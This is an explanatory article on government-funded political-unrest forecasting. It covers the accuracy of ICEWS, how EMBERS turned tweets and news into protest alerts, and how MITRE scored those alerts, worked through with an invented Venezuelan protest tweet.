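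The same article gives O'Brien's results for ICEWS itself. Accuracy was generally above 90 per cent, but the models placed only a little over half of the beginnings and endings of crises in the right year. They did especially badly on domestic political crises, which O'Brien suggested might be harder to forecast because they are less violent.

### The dispute over Egypt

On 11 February 2011, the day Mubarak resigned, *Wired* published Shachtman's (2011) *Pentagon's Prediction Software Didn't Spot Egypt Unrest*. He reported that US military and intelligence agencies had spent more than $125 million in three years on computer models to forecast political unrest, and that none of the models seemed to have forecast the uprising in Egypt. That sum covered ICEWS and many other projects.

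Pentagon insiders had told Shachtman that ICEWS was the most promising of these projects in the near term. Using O'Brien's 2010 article, he reported that its modellers had forecast 4 of 16 rebellions, political upheavals and outbreaks of ethnic violence in the right quarter of the year, and 9 of the 16 in the right year. Recall was therefore 25 per cent by quarter and 56 per cent by year. Neither figure accounts for false alarms.

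In *Prediction versus Explanation?* (2013), a post on the Duke team's blog, Predictive Heuristics, the modellers pointed out that *Wired* had criticised ICEWS for missing the Arab Spring even though the project covered only Asia. None of its 29 countries was in the Middle East or North Africa, so ICEWS had made no forecast about Egypt.

But the reply does not address the 16 events, which came from ICEWS's own tests. There is also little reason to think ICEWS would have warned of the uprising if it had covered Egypt. The protests that brought down Mubarak would probably have counted as a domestic political crisis, the kind O'Brien's models forecast worst.

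### When the models covered the whole world

The Duke team soon built a worldwide model of civil conflict. In *Learning from the Past and Stepping into the Future*, Ward, Metternich and colleagues (2013) first tested a well-known older model, James Fearon and David Laitin's from 2003, which explains civil wars mainly by features such as income, population and mountainous terrain. With a warning threshold of 10 per cent, it correctly forecast 15 of the 40 civil conflicts that began between 2000 and 2009. It also raised 245 false alarms, so about 94 per cent of its warnings were wrong.

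Fearon and Laitin had not designed their model for forecasting. Predictive Heuristics explains that such features are of limited use for forecasting because they differ between countries but hardly change from month to month. Mountains may help to explain why one country has more wars than another, but they cannot show in which month a war will start. Event data were so important to ICEWS because they can change quickly.

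The new model combined counts of hostile events with the share of the population excluded from power, child mortality, the type of government and events in neighbouring countries. Serious events such as protests, fighting and killings had nearly twice the effect of demands and threats. Hostile events in neighbouring countries raised the risk, unlike in the earlier model of rebellion in Asia.

The test data contained 2,067 country-months, 286 of them with a civil conflict. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the model correctly forecast 199 of the 286 and raised 33 false alarms. Its precision was 86 per cent, its recall 70 per cent and its accuracy 94 per cent. A model that always forecast peace would have been 86 per cent accurate. Lowering the threshold to 10 per cent raised recall to 86 per cent but cut precision to 68 per cent.

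These are strong results, but they mostly concern wars that had already begun. Four conflicts started during the test period, and the model gave them these probabilities in the month they started:

| Country | Start of conflict | Forecast probability |
|---|---|---|
| Senegal | December 2011 | 26% |
| Nigeria | March 2011 | 11% |
| Libya | March 2011 | 0.044% |
| Syria | October 2011 | 0.037% |

The model gave Syria a chance of about 1 in 2,700, although the unrest there had been in the news for seven months. At the 50 per cent threshold, it missed all four. One likely reason is that it gave each country its own baseline, estimated from past data, and Libya and Syria had no civil war in those years. Separate baselines help with countries where fighting goes on for decades, but they make it harder to forecast a country's first war in a long time.

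The team did not compare its model with one that simply repeats the past, arguing that such a model explains nothing. That is reasonable for studying the causes of war, but for a commander who wants a warning, this comparison is the most useful one. If the other conflicts continued without a break, a forecast that every country would stay as it had been the month before would have caught 282 of the 286 months of conflict. Like the team's model, it would have missed all four months in which a conflict began.

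Ward and colleagues admit that the model missed the violence in Libya, and argue that forecasting helps researchers find out what they got wrong.

### What became of ICEWS

DARPA handed ICEWS over to the Office of Naval Research, which funded the worldwide version. By 2013 ICEWS was making forecasts six months ahead. That year a US government-sponsored forecasting tournament gave participants access to ICEWS information, according to Predictive Heuristics. Two of the tournament's questions were whether insurgencies would begin in Chad and in Mozambique.

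In about 2015 ICEWS became a "program of record", an established Defense Department programme with its own place in the budget. *Data Analytics Programs Help Predict Global Unrest*, an article from AFCEA, an association for military communications and intelligence, describes 100 models covering 177 countries. The system forecast each event with several models and combined them through Bayesian model averaging, which gives more weight to models that have done well in the past. A planning network used by US Strategic Command also had a classified version.

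The forecasting models used no social media. About 80 per cent of the data came from English-language news, and the developers wanted to cut that share to about half by the end of 2016 to reduce Western bias. Lockheed Martin's tool for analysing social media, iSENT, was separate from the forecasts.

The article's main success story is Paraguay, whose parliament removed the president in June 2012. Three months earlier, analysts using ICEWS had forecast that the country might have a domestic political crisis. It is hard to judge how good the forecast was without knowing its probability or how many similar warnings were not followed by a crisis. Goodman's *The EMBERS Project Can Predict the Future With Twitter* credits EMBERS with predicting the same impeachment, although EMBERS did not start issuing alerts until five months later.

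Members of the Duke team later published their own forecasts of "irregular leadership change", such as a coup. For the first half of 2015, Predictive Heuristics ranked Burkina Faso first in the world, with a probability of 5.8 per cent, followed by Egypt with 5.5 per cent. Yemen was not among the top seven, but Houthi rebels forced its president to resign that January. Low probabilities are to be expected for such rare events, but they give an official little to act on.

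The ICEWS event records, which EMBERS and other systems used, have outlasted the forecasts. Masad recalls in *Getting Started with ICEWS in Python* that for years only the Defense Department and a few academics could use the records, before a public version came out. The list of past crises also became public in 2015, but its catalogue entry now describes it as "no longer supported".

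## How the EMBERS system turned posts and news into protest alerts

Unlike ICEWS, EMBERS (Early Model Based Event Recognition using Surrogates) had to predict the town and day of a protest. The surrogates are public signals, such as tweets or exchange rates, that change along with something harder to observe.

Following an invented tweet through the system shows how it worked. Suppose that on Monday 12 May 2014 a teacher in Mérida, a city in western Venezuela, posts, "Estudiantes y maestros convocan una marcha este viernes en Mérida: ¡que el gobierno pague los sueldos!" ("Students and teachers are calling a march this Friday in Mérida: the government must pay the wages!").

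EMBERS collected tweets, identified the date and place each one referred to, ran them through several forecasting models, and selected which of the resulting alerts to send.

### Collecting the data

EMBERS consisted of about 100 small programs running on 12 virtual machines rented from Amazon. Each program did one job, such as finding a tweet's location, and passed its results to the next. Doyle and colleagues explain that the team's members worked in different places and had to build their parts separately, so they needed a design that made the parts easy to connect.

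Ramakrishnan and colleagues reported that in early 2014 the system handled between 200 and 2,000 messages a second and issued about 40 alerts a day. Later that year, Doyle and colleagues reported that it took in about 4.6 million messages a day and issued about 50 alerts. That intake is only about 53 messages a second, so the earlier figure probably includes traffic between the system's own programs. According to *EMBERS*, a Virginia Tech flyer about the project, the system issued 45 to 50 alerts a day and won OSI's forecasting tournament in March 2014.

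EMBERS collected news and blog posts through RSS, a format that websites use to announce new articles. *Combining Heterogeneous Data Sources for Civil Unrest Forecasting* (Korkmaz, Cadena and colleagues, 2015) describes data from 6,236 news sites and 3,262 blogs, as well as about 500 million tweets, a 10 per cent sample of those sent in Latin America between November 2012 and August 2014.

Only about 5 per cent of tweets carried coordinates, which made it hard to identify those from Latin America. People who posted tweets with coordinates had smartphones and tended to be better off, so they did not represent the population well. The team therefore also included tweets with a place tag, a location in the user's profile or a place name in the text.

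### Working out the date

Rosette, a commercial program from Basis Technology, identified the language of each text, split it into words and marked the names of people, places and organisations. It also reduced words to their dictionary forms, so "convocan" (they are calling) became "convocar" (to call). A later program could then find every form of a verb by searching for just one.

People announcing a protest often write "tomorrow" or "on Friday" rather than a full date. A program called TIMEN turned these expressions into calendar dates, using the day of publication and the surrounding words. Ramakrishnan and colleagues cite a tweet saying that a trade union will meet "mañana" (tomorrow), which the system converted to 15 January 2013. In the Mérida tweet, "este viernes" (this Friday) would become 16 May 2014.

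A mistake at this step could ruin the forecasts that depended on it. In early 2015 the team replaced TIMEN with HeidelTime, which covered more languages but not Portuguese, so they translated its Spanish rules. The translated rules missed many dates. In *EMBERS at 4 years*, Muthiah and colleagues give this as a reason why the system failed to forecast the sharp rise in protests in Brazil in March 2015. They describe a similar problem in Mexico, where Twitter users referred to protests on 1 December 2014 as "#1Dmx", which EMBERS did not recognise as a date.

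The system also scored the sentiment of texts using a list of words that people had rated for how pleasant, exciting and controlling they felt. Ramakrishnan and colleagues do not list these scores among the inputs to the protest models.

### Working out the place

EMBERS located a tweet by its coordinates if it had any, and otherwise by its place tag. If it had neither, the system searched the user's profile and the text for place names. The Mérida tweet has no coordinates or tag, but the teacher's profile gives her location as "Mérida, Venezuela", so EMBERS assigns the tweet to that city.

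With these rules, EMBERS can place a protest in the city someone is writing from instead of the city they are writing about. If the teacher had posted the same tweet from Caracas with her phone's location switched on, EMBERS would have given priority to the coordinates and placed the march in the wrong city.

News articles are harder to link to one location because they often mention several places, such as the scene of the protest, the reporter's location and the newspaper's home town. For these, EMBERS used probabilistic soft logic, a method that weighs many uncertain clues together. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues explain how it works in *Planned Protest Modeling in News and Social Media* (2015).

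Each statement has a truth value between 0 and 1 instead of being simply true or false. One rule is that if an article contains a place name, and the name refers to a certain town, then the article is about that town. To combine the two conditions, the method uses this formula:

truth of "A and B" = the larger of 0 and (truth of A + truth of B − 1)

Suppose an article certainly contains the name "Mérida", so that condition has a truth value of 1.0. Mexico and Venezuela each have a Mérida, and the system treats larger places as more likely, so it might give 0.7 to the much larger Mexican city and 0.3 to the Venezuelan one. Together, the rule's conditions then have a truth value of 0.7 for Mexico (1.0 + 0.7 − 1) and 0.3 for Venezuela.

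An answer breaks the rule if it gives the rule's conclusion a lower truth value than its conditions, and the size of the gap measures how badly. The system looks for the set of values that breaks the rules least overall, giving important rules more weight. With no other clues, it would choose the Mexican city. If the article also mentions Venezuela, another rule favours that country, and a third requires the city and country to agree. Together, these two rules can outweigh the difference in population.

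Names of people and organisations also provide clues to location, as in "mayor of Buenos Aires". Rules based on these names have half the weight of rules based on place names, because a mayor may be speaking about events elsewhere.

### Five models

Five models then used the data to make separate forecasts:

| Model | Data | What it looked for |
|---|---|---|
| Planned protest | News, blogs, tweets, Facebook | Announcements of protests |
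| Volume | News, blogs, tweets, exchange rates, Tor use, ICEWS, GDELT | Changes in protest-related words and other daily figures |
| Dynamic query expansion | Tweets | Local bursts of tweets about a new grievance |
| Cascades | Tweets | Talk of protest spreading between users |
| Baseline | Past protests in the gold standard report | Protests that keep recurring |

The team tuned each model for high precision and relied on combining the models for recall. A model could miss many protests and still be useful if most of its alerts were right and other models caught some of the protests it missed.

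### Announced protests

The planned protest model searched for announcements of upcoming protests. Muthiah, Huang and colleagues checked the background of 288 protests and found advance announcements for 225 (78 per cent). Another 49 seemed spontaneous, and the researchers could not classify the other 14. They argue that organisers need large crowds to have an effect, and that it is hard to gather them without publishing a time and place.

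The model filtered texts with a list of phrases. The researchers began with four nouns (demonstration, march, protest and strike) and their translations, and combined them with verbs such as "plan" and "announce". They then collected sentences that contained one of the nouns and a future date. A program that analyses grammar picked out the words linked to the noun, which produced new phrases such as "convocar protesta". After an expert checked the results, the list had 112 phrases for news and blogs and 156 for tweets.

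A phrase could match a sentence even if other words came between its parts. Each phrase had its own limit on how many, based on the average number in the example sentences. "Plan protest", with a limit of four, matches "The students are planning a couple big protests tomorrow", because three words separate "planning" from "protests".

A matching sentence also had to contain a future date. If it did, the model used the location from the earlier step, and a naive Bayes classifier chose the population protesting and the reason for the protest. The classifier learns how often each word appears in each category. For example, it might learn that "maestros" usually appears in reports of protests by the education sector.

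Tweets also needed at least 20 retweets. This stopped the model from issuing an alert based on one person's joke or call for a march that nobody else supported. It probably also excluded real protests in small towns, where a local union's tweet might get only five retweets.

Facebook was simpler. The model searched for public event pages containing "protest" or a synonym, and most of these already gave the date, the group involved and the place, sometimes down to the street.

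If the Mérida tweet gets 23 retweets, it passes every test. It has "convocan" and "marcha" one word apart, and a future date in the same sentence. The classifier would probably choose education as the population, and employment and wages as the reason. The tweet would have been missed by a rival system from HRL Laboratories, which looked only for dates written as a month name and a number. According to Muthiah and colleagues, expressions such as "tomorrow" and "next Tuesday" are more common than such dates.

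The model relied on announcements, so it could not detect protests that nobody had announced. It followed the Venezuelan protests of early 2014 better than the Brazilian ones of June 2013, many of which were spontaneous. It also processed each text separately. If one article announced a nationwide strike on Friday without naming any towns, the model could not use other articles to work out where people would march. EMBERS forecast a nationwide event in Mexico for 1 December 2014, but it missed the individual cities.

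### Counting protest words

The volume model used a day's figures to estimate the probability of a protest somewhere in the country the next day, even if no protest had been announced.

Most of the figures were word counts. Political scientists and experts on Latin America compiled a dictionary of 962 protest-related words, phrases and names, including "marcha" (march), "estudiantes" (students), "gobierno" (government) and the Venezuelan opposition leader Henrique Capriles. The model used only texts that contained at least three different entries from the dictionary. This helps exclude tweets that use "march" in an unrelated sense, but it also excludes short tweets about protests, such as "protest tomorrow".

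The Mérida tweet contains "estudiantes", "marcha" and "gobierno", so it would add one to Venezuela's count for each of these words on 12 May. The model would use the counts, but not the tweet's meaning, to forecast whether there would be a protest on Tuesday 13 May, even though the tweet is about Friday.

In the version that Korkmaz and colleagues describe, the model had 2,988 inputs for each day:

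| Source | Number of inputs |
|---|---|
| Twitter | 962 |
| News | 962 |
| Blogs | 962 |
| GDELT | 60 |
| ICEWS | 40 |
| Exchange rate against the dollar | 1 |
| Requests to Tor | 1 |

It multiplied each input, x, by a coefficient, β, and added up the results to get a score, s:

s = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + β₂₉₈₈x₂₉₈₈

It then turned the score into the probability of a protest the next day, in the same way as the Duke team's model of rebellion.

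The difficulty is choosing 2,988 coefficients with only 669 days of data. With so many inputs, some will match the pattern of past protests by pure chance, and an ordinary regression could use them to fit the past almost perfectly while forecasting badly. The researchers therefore used LASSO (least absolute shrinkage and selection operator), which adds a penalty for large coefficients. In its standard form, LASSO chooses the coefficients that make this total as small as possible:

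Σ (outcome − prediction)² + λ × (|β₁| + |β₂| + … + |β₂₉₈₈|)

The outcome is 1 for a day with a protest and 0 for a day without one. The first part measures how far the predictions are from these outcomes. The second part is the penalty, and λ sets its weight. A logistic model like this one uses a different measure of error, suited to probabilities, but the same penalty.

The penalty sets most coefficients to exactly zero. If λ is 5, raising a coefficient from 0 to 0.1 adds 0.5 to the penalty. If that change reduces the error by only 0.3 for the word "alcalde" (mayor), the sum of error and penalty rises, so the coefficient stays at zero and the word drops out of the model. If the same change for the exchange rate reduces the error by 0.8, the sum falls and the exchange rate stays in.

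Penalising the squares of the coefficients instead would keep both inputs in, because the same step from 0 to 0.1 would add only 0.05 (5 × 0.1²). Smaller steps would add even less, so almost every input would end up with a small coefficient.

The researchers first put all the inputs on the same scale so the penalty did not depend on their units. To choose λ, they split the training days into ten parts, fitted the model to nine and tested it on the tenth, repeating this until each part had been used once for testing.

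The model selected different inputs in different countries. It used the exchange rate only in Brazil and Tor only in Venezuela, where people had more reason to hide their identities. In Brazil it selected the word "racismo", which became more common in the news a few days before an anti-racism protest in the capital in January 2014. It also selected "comerciante" (trader), which peaked on days when traders protested, so its use may partly reflect reports of protests already under way.

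ICEWS and GDELT were weak predictors, which surprised Korkmaz and colleagues because most of the protests were about government policy. The result is less surprising given that Wang and colleagues found in a 2016 comparison that both datasets agreed poorly with the gold standard report, especially on daily counts.

Using several sources helped in some cases. When protests surged in Venezuela around May 2014, activity rose on blogs but not on Twitter. The model still used a fixed dictionary, and it could not predict which town would have a protest, who would take part or why. Korkmaz and colleagues report F1 scores of 0.68 to 0.95, but these are somewhat inflated. They turned probabilities into yes-or-no forecasts using the threshold that worked best on the test days themselves, which a live system cannot know in advance.

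### Finding new protest words

EMBERS's third model, dynamic query expansion, started with a few general words and used each day's tweets to identify what people were protesting about. In 2014 it linked toilet paper, which no expert would have thought to put in a dictionary of protest words, to Venezuelan protests over a shortage of it.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Unsupervised Spatial Event Detection in Targeted Domains*, describe the method. A user picks ten tweets about unrest, and the program takes five typical words from them, such as "protesta" and "marcha". It finds the tweets containing these seed words and gives a weight to every other word in them. Words and tweets then affect each other's weights:

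weight of a word = rarity of the word × total weight of the tweets containing it

weight of a tweet = total weight of its words + total weight of the tweets linked to it by replies

The program also weights hashtags, links and users, so a person's frequent tweets about protests can make their other tweets seem more relevant.

In a simplified, invented example, two tweets each contain "protesta", "papel higiénico" (toilet paper) and "hoy" (today). Each tweet has a weight of 1. "Papel higiénico" is usually rare on Twitter and has a rarity of 3, so its weight is 3 × 2 = 6. "Hoy" appears in tweets about everything and has a rarity of 0.1, so its weight is 0.1 × 2 = 0.2.

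A third tweet says "Three hours in the queue for papel higiénico, everyone to the square". It has none of the seed words, but in the next round it gains a weight of 6 from "papel higiénico". It then passes some of that weight to "queue" and "square", which bring in more tweets. Tweets with high weights replace those with low weights until the list stabilises, usually after three to five rounds.

Zhao and colleagues prove that repeating these steps leads to one stable set of weights. The process therefore always ends, but it can still select irrelevant words. In July 2012 the program correctly selected "#YoSoy132", the name of a Mexican student movement, and "#Megamarcha". It also wrongly selected the name of Eugenio Derbez, a Mexican celebrity whose wedding was near one of the protests.

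The program then groups tweets into events if they share vocabulary and come from places close to each other. The vocabulary helps separate protests in the same city on the same day, such as those held by #YoSoy132 and sanitation workers in Mexico City on 27 September 2012. The program compares each group with randomised data and keeps those with less than a 5 per cent probability of arising by chance. In EMBERS, a classifier then chose the population and reason for each alert.

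The method's main limitation is that it mostly detects protests that are already happening. Zhao and colleagues tested it by checking whether it found a protest in the right city on the right day. Between 66 and 98 per cent of its detections were correct, depending on the country, and it found between 35 and 82 per cent of the protests. Under OSI's rules, such a detection could still count as a successful forecast if it came at least a day before the first newspaper report.

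### How talk of protest spreads

The cascades model measured whether talk of protest was spreading from user to user. *Forecasting Social Unrest Using Activity Cascades* (Cadena, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2015) applied it to a set of 353 million tweets from Brazil, Mexico and Venezuela, keeping only the 12 million or so that contained at least three protest-related keywords.

A cascade starts with one user's tweet. If a follower posts a protest-related tweet within a set time, that tweet joins the cascade. The follower's followers then have the same amount of time to join, and so on until nobody else does.

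Suppose the limit is four hours, which the researchers used in several of their analyses, and the teacher in Mérida tweets at noon. Her follower Ana tweets about a protest at 2 p.m., so Ana's tweet joins the cascade. Luis follows Ana and tweets at 5 p.m. His tweet joins too because it comes three hours after Ana's, even though it comes five hours after the teacher's. Another of the teacher's followers, who doesn't follow Ana or Luis, tweets at 6 p.m. That tweet doesn't join because it comes six hours after the teacher's.

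The users in this example don't have to repeat or reply to each other's messages, so Ana may have been reacting to the television news without having seen the teacher's tweet. The researchers therefore also built cascades from retweets and mentions, which are better evidence that one user influenced another.

They used a mathematical model to work out when cascades stay small. In the simplest case, every user has k followers, who all follow back, and posts about protests at an average rate of α tweets an hour. A tweet can attract others for an average of Δ hours. Cascades die out quickly if:

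α × k × Δ < 1

This means each tweet leads to fewer than one further tweet on average, much as an epidemic fades if each patient infects fewer than one other person. If users have 50 followers each, tweet about protests once every ten days (240 hours) and have a four-hour limit, the result is 50 × 4 / 240, or 0.83, and cascades soon die out. If they tweet twice as often, the result is 1.67 and a cascade can grow large. For real networks, where some people have many more followers than others, Cadena and colleagues replace k with the spectral radius, a measure of how well connected the whole network is.

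This explains why large cascades are rare and may be a sign of something unusual. Large cascades also need broad participation. Even when the researchers chose the best-connected users, they needed about 80 per cent of the original participants to produce a cascade 80 per cent as large.

To forecast protests, the researchers calculated 114 figures for each day, including the number of cascades and their average size, duration and growth. Many of these measured nearly the same thing, so when two figures had a correlation above 0.7, the researchers dropped one. That left 13, and LASSO then removed more. The useful ones were how long cascades lasted and how fast they grew. The model used these to estimate the probability of a protest one or two days later.

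One Brazilian cascade began with tweets about a nightclub fire that killed 231 people in Santa Maria in January 2013. The next day, 35,000 people marched in the city. The tweets reported the fire but did not call for a protest, so the planned protest model would have had no call to detect.

The cascades model forecast the date of a protest but not the town, the population or the reason. In the month Ramakrishnan and colleagues used to compare the five models, it produced alerts for only two of the ten countries, Argentina and Venezuela.

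The model's best-known test is also weaker than it looks. Cadena and colleagues applied the model retrospectively to Brazil in June 2013, when there were protests on 29 of the 30 days. Of its 26 alerts, 25 were correct. Overall, its forecasts were right on 83 per cent of days, while forecasting a protest every day would have been right on 97 per cent.

### Protests that keep happening

The baseline model used only the gold standard report's list of past protests, not news or social media. It looked for combinations of place, reason, population and day of the week that had occurred at least twice in the previous three months, and forecast that they would occur again two weeks later.

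This works for protests with a routine. In Argentina and Chile, for example, mothers whose children disappeared under the military dictatorships protest in the same square on the same day of the week. But about two-thirds of the combinations in a typical three-month period occurred only once, so the model ignored them. It also could not forecast a new kind of protest.

EMBERS's baseline model was separate from the base-rate model that the EMBERS team used for comparison. Its alerts had an average quality score of 3.0 out of 4 in the month that Ramakrishnan and colleagues studied. The cascades model had the same score, and the other three models scored slightly lower. Some of EMBERS's correct forecasts therefore did not rely on tweets or news about coming protests.

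### Choosing which alerts to send

The models often forecast the same protest, and some of their alerts were incomplete. A final program, called the fusion and suppression engine, turned the models' alerts into a single set.

The program began by removing duplicates. If a new alert had the same place, reason, population and date as an earlier one, the program discarded it. If only the dates differed, by no more than two days, it treated the new alert as an update. For example, if a newspaper reported on Tuesday that the Mérida march would take place on Saturday 17 May instead of Friday, EMBERS would change the date of its existing alert rather than forecast a second march.

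The program then filled in missing details with those most common in past protests. For example, if the volume model forecast a protest in Venezuela without specifying a city, the program might fill in Caracas. This could raise an alert's score without any new evidence about where the protest would be.

It also rewrote alerts that looked improbable. If a location error put the teachers' march in a village outside Mérida where teachers had never protested, the program would move the alert to the most likely city within a certain distance, in this case Mérida. Ramakrishnan and colleagues acknowledge that an improbable alert may be correct. The rule improves forecasts of ordinary protests but can make a correct forecast of an unusual one wrong, as it would if the teachers really were planning to march in the village.

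Finally, the program held back weak alerts. One version used a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict each alert's score. The forest was trained on earlier alerts and the protests they had matched. Suppose five alerts have predicted scores of 3.6, 3.4, 3.0, 2.4 and 2.1, an average of 2.9. If the program sends only those above 2.8, the average rises to 3.3. But if the other two would also have matched real protests, EMBERS misses those protests and its recall falls.

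The team could raise the most common quality score from about 2.25 to about 3.2 by changing the threshold. This made the system send fewer poor forecasts but did not improve the underlying forecasts. It can be a sensible choice for a reader who has time for only a few alerts, but a rise in average quality does not necessarily mean better forecasting. According to Doyle and colleagues, the selection also took account of each model's past performance and the expected number of protests.

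### The finished alert

The alert for the march in Mérida might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Date sent | 12 May 2014 |
| Date of protest | 16 May 2014 |
| Place | Mérida, Mérida state, Venezuela |
| Population | Education |
| Reason | Employment and wages |
| Violence | None expected |
| Probability | 0.80 |

The team considered how reliable each model and data source had been when setting the probability. The population came from 11 categories and the reason from seven, so the alert cannot include the detail that the government owes the teachers their wages.

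Besides emailing the alert, EMBERS stored every message it had collected and a record of each processing step. An analyst who doubted the forecast could use this audit trail to find the original tweet, check how the system had interpreted "este viernes", and remove individual sources to see how the forecast changed.

The team later added a program that wrote a short English summary of each alert. *EMBERS at 4 years*, by Muthiah and colleagues, includes an example that forecasts a violent protest by the business sector in Caracas on 18 February 2014. The summary names the opposition leader Leopoldo López and gives inflation and crime as reasons for the protests. It also gives one statistic to 14 decimal places and dates an accusation by President Nicolás Maduro to 16 December 2014, ten months after the protest it forecasts.

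## How an alert is scored against what happened

MITRE judged the alerts in OSI. For an alert like the one for Mérida, it had to find out which protests took place in Venezuela around that date and decide which of them, if any, the alert forecast. IARPA chose MITRE as its tester in November 2011, five months before the programme began, according to *Open Source Indicators Project*, Reed's catalogue entry for OSI's handbook and event data.

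### How MITRE listed the real protests

MITRE's analysts compiled the gold standard report (GSR) by reading a small set of respected newspapers for each of ten Latin American countries. For every protest they found, they recorded the date, the town, who protested and why, whether there was violence, and when the newspaper reported it.

Saraf and Ramakrishnan, in *EMBERS AutoGSR*, put the work at 258 to 358 hours a week, shared between 10 to 15 part-time analysts, two quality checkers and a manager. They estimate that only about one in nine articles containing a protest word reports a protest. The word "marcha", for example, also appears in "poner en marcha", which means to start something. People also had to decide whether conflicting stories described the same event, as Matheny explained in AFCEA's *Open Source Intelligence Offers Crystal Ball Capability*.

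The list leaves out any protest that the chosen newspapers did not report. In Brazil, MITRE used the electronic version of the printed newspaper *O Globo* but not g1, the same company's live news site. In late 2015, Saraf and Ramakrishnan's program for automatically drafting such lists used both by mistake, and about three-quarters of the Brazilian protests it recorded were missing from MITRE's list. They attribute this to g1's fast-changing stories, which the program counted as separate events. Some of the extra records may also have been real protests that the printed paper did not report.

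Research on Egypt suggests which protests such lists miss. A study summarised by the Mershon Center (2022) compared a locally sourced list of protests from January 2012 to July 2013 with ACLED and SCAD, two widely used datasets. Both datasets overcounted large, urban, violent and political events. The local list undercounted small labour protests outside the capital that activists had recorded.

If the GSR has the same gap, a correct alert for a teachers' march in a small town counts as a false alarm when newspapers don't report the march. This makes precision look worse than it is. Recall is measured only on reported protests, so it doesn't show how well the system forecasts unreported ones.

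The research teams also trained their systems on the list. According to IARPA's *OSI Overview Briefing*, they would receive a list of events from the year before the programme and then a new list every month. A system could therefore learn both which protests happen and which ones newspapers cover, and its scores would not distinguish between the two.

### Four dates

Every pairing of an alert with a protest involves four dates. For alert 8691, which forecast a protest in Curitiba, they were:

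| Date | Alert 8691 |
|---|---|
| Forecast date, when EMBERS sent the alert | 3 March 2013 |
| Predicted date of the protest | 10 March |
| Actual date of the protest | 8 March |
| Reported date, when a newspaper covered it | 9 March |

The lead time of six days runs from the forecast date to the reported date. The two-day gap between the predicted and actual dates is measured separately and shows how accurate the alert was.

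An alert can therefore count even if the system sends it after the event has begun, as in Matheny's flu example. If a crowd burns buses in Caracas on a Saturday evening and a newspaper reports the riot on Monday, an alert sent on Sunday has a lead time of one day.

The choice of newspapers also affects the measured lead time, because printed papers usually report an event the next day at the earliest. If MITRE had taken its reported dates from a live news site, many one-day leads would have disappeared.

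### The quality score

The quality score measures how well an alert's details fit the protest. It is the sum of four scores, each with a maximum of 1:

quality score = date score + location score + event-type score + population score

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define the date score as:

date score = 1 − (days between the predicted and actual dates, up to 7) / 7

An alert with the right date scores 1, and one that is seven days out scores 0.

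There are two versions of the location score. One gives a third of a point each for the right country, state and city:

location score = c/3 + (c × s)/3 + (c × s × t)/3

Here c, s and t stand for the country, state and city (or town), and each is 1 if correct and 0 if not. Multiplying them means that the city counts only if the state is right, and the state only if the country is right. The other version uses the distance between the two cities:

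location score = 0.33 + 0.66 × (1 − (distance in km, up to 300) / 300)

The two versions can give very different scores. Two towns 20 kilometres apart on either side of a state border score 0.33 under the first version and 0.95 under the second. Manaus and Tabatinga, which are more than 1,000 kilometres apart but both in the Brazilian state of Amazonas, score 0.67 under the first and 0.33 under the second.

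The event-type score gives a third of a point for forecasting a protest, a third for getting the reason for the protest right and a third for correctly forecasting whether it would be violent. The population score is 1 if the alert names the right group and 0 otherwise.

Suppose the Mérida alert forecasts a peaceful protest over wages by the education sector on 16 May. The closest protest on MITRE's list is a violent one over wages by medical workers on 18 May in El Vigía, another town in the same state.

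| Part of the alert | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Date | Two days off | 1 − 2/7 = 0.71 |
| Location | Right country and state, wrong city | 0.67 |
| Event type | Right reason, wrong about violence | 0.67 |
| Population | Wrong | 0 |
| Total | | 2.05 |

The distance version of the location score would raise the total to about 2.25, because the towns are about 55 kilometres apart. With either version, the alert gets more than half marks for a violent protest by different people in a different town. If MITRE pairs the alert with that protest, it also counts as a full success in the precision figure, because precision and recall don't depend on the quality score.

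An alert can only match a protest in the same country, so every match gets a third of a point for the country and another third for forecasting a protest. The lowest possible score for a match is therefore 0.67, which also makes half marks less impressive than they might seem.

The weights are debatable. An alert loses a full point for naming the wrong population but only a third of a point for forecasting a peaceful march that turns into a riot, though an embassy would probably care more about the second error.

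OSI's scoring also seems to have varied in its details. Ramakrishnan and colleagues describe the event-type score as tiered like the location score, so getting the violence right would earn nothing if the reason was wrong. Saraf and Ramakrishnan add the three parts. Alert 8691's score of 3.09 fits only the sum, because the alert had the wrong reason and could have reached 3.09 under the tiered rule only with a location score above the maximum.

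### Scoring the probability

An alert's probability, p, gets its own score, which is the Brier score turned round so that higher is better:

probability score = 1 − (o − p)²

The outcome, o, is 1 if the alert matches a protest and 0 if it does not. An alert with a probability of 0.8 scores 0.96 (1 − 0.2²) if it matches a protest and 0.36 (1 − 0.8²) if it doesn't. The average covers every alert, matched or not.

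A system that gave every alert a probability of 50 per cent would score 0.75 whatever happened. IARPA's targets, listed in Muthiah and colleagues' review of EMBERS, were 0.60 after one year, 0.70 after two and 0.85 after three. A system could therefore meet the first two targets without distinguishing its better alerts from its worse ones.

The probability is also the chance that an alert will have any eligible match. If the Mérida alert has a probability of 0.80 and MITRE pairs it with the protest in El Vigía, its probability score is 0.96, the same as for a perfect forecast.

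### Pairing alerts with protests

Before scoring a pair, the scorer checks that the alert and the protest are eligible to match:

- The alert came at least one day before the news report.
- Both are in the same country.
- The predicted and actual dates are no more than seven days apart.
- Under an optional stricter rule, the two places are no more than 300 kilometres apart.

Under these rules, an alert can score well even if its predicted date is a week off. Suppose EMBERS sends an alert on 12 May for a protest on 19 May, but the protest takes place on 12 May and newspapers report it on 13 May. The alert and the protest are still an eligible pair, with a lead time of one day. If every other detail is right, the pair scores 3 out of 4, although anyone who relied on the alert would have prepared for the wrong week.

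An alert may be eligible to match dozens of protests, and vice versa. The scorer pairs each alert with at most one protest, and each protest with at most one alert, so a system can't get credit for ten alerts about one march. It chooses the set of pairs with the highest total quality score, a method known as maximum-weight matching.

Suppose there are two alerts, A and B, and two protests, 1 and 2, in order of date. The quality scores of the possible pairs are:

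| | Protest 1 | Protest 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Alert A | 3.4 | 3.1 |
| Alert B | 3.2 | 2.0 |

The best single pair is A with 1, but it leaves B with 2, for a total of 5.4. Pairing A with 2 and B with 1 gives 6.3, so the scorer uses those pairs. This raises the average quality of the same two forecasts from 2.7 to 3.15.

The higher total comes from pairing the earlier alert with the later protest and the later alert with the earlier protest. Critics objected to such crossed pairs, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues also tried a rule that forbids them. That rule would give a total of 5.4 in this example. EMBERS had fewer matches and lower quality under it, but still did better than the base-rate model.

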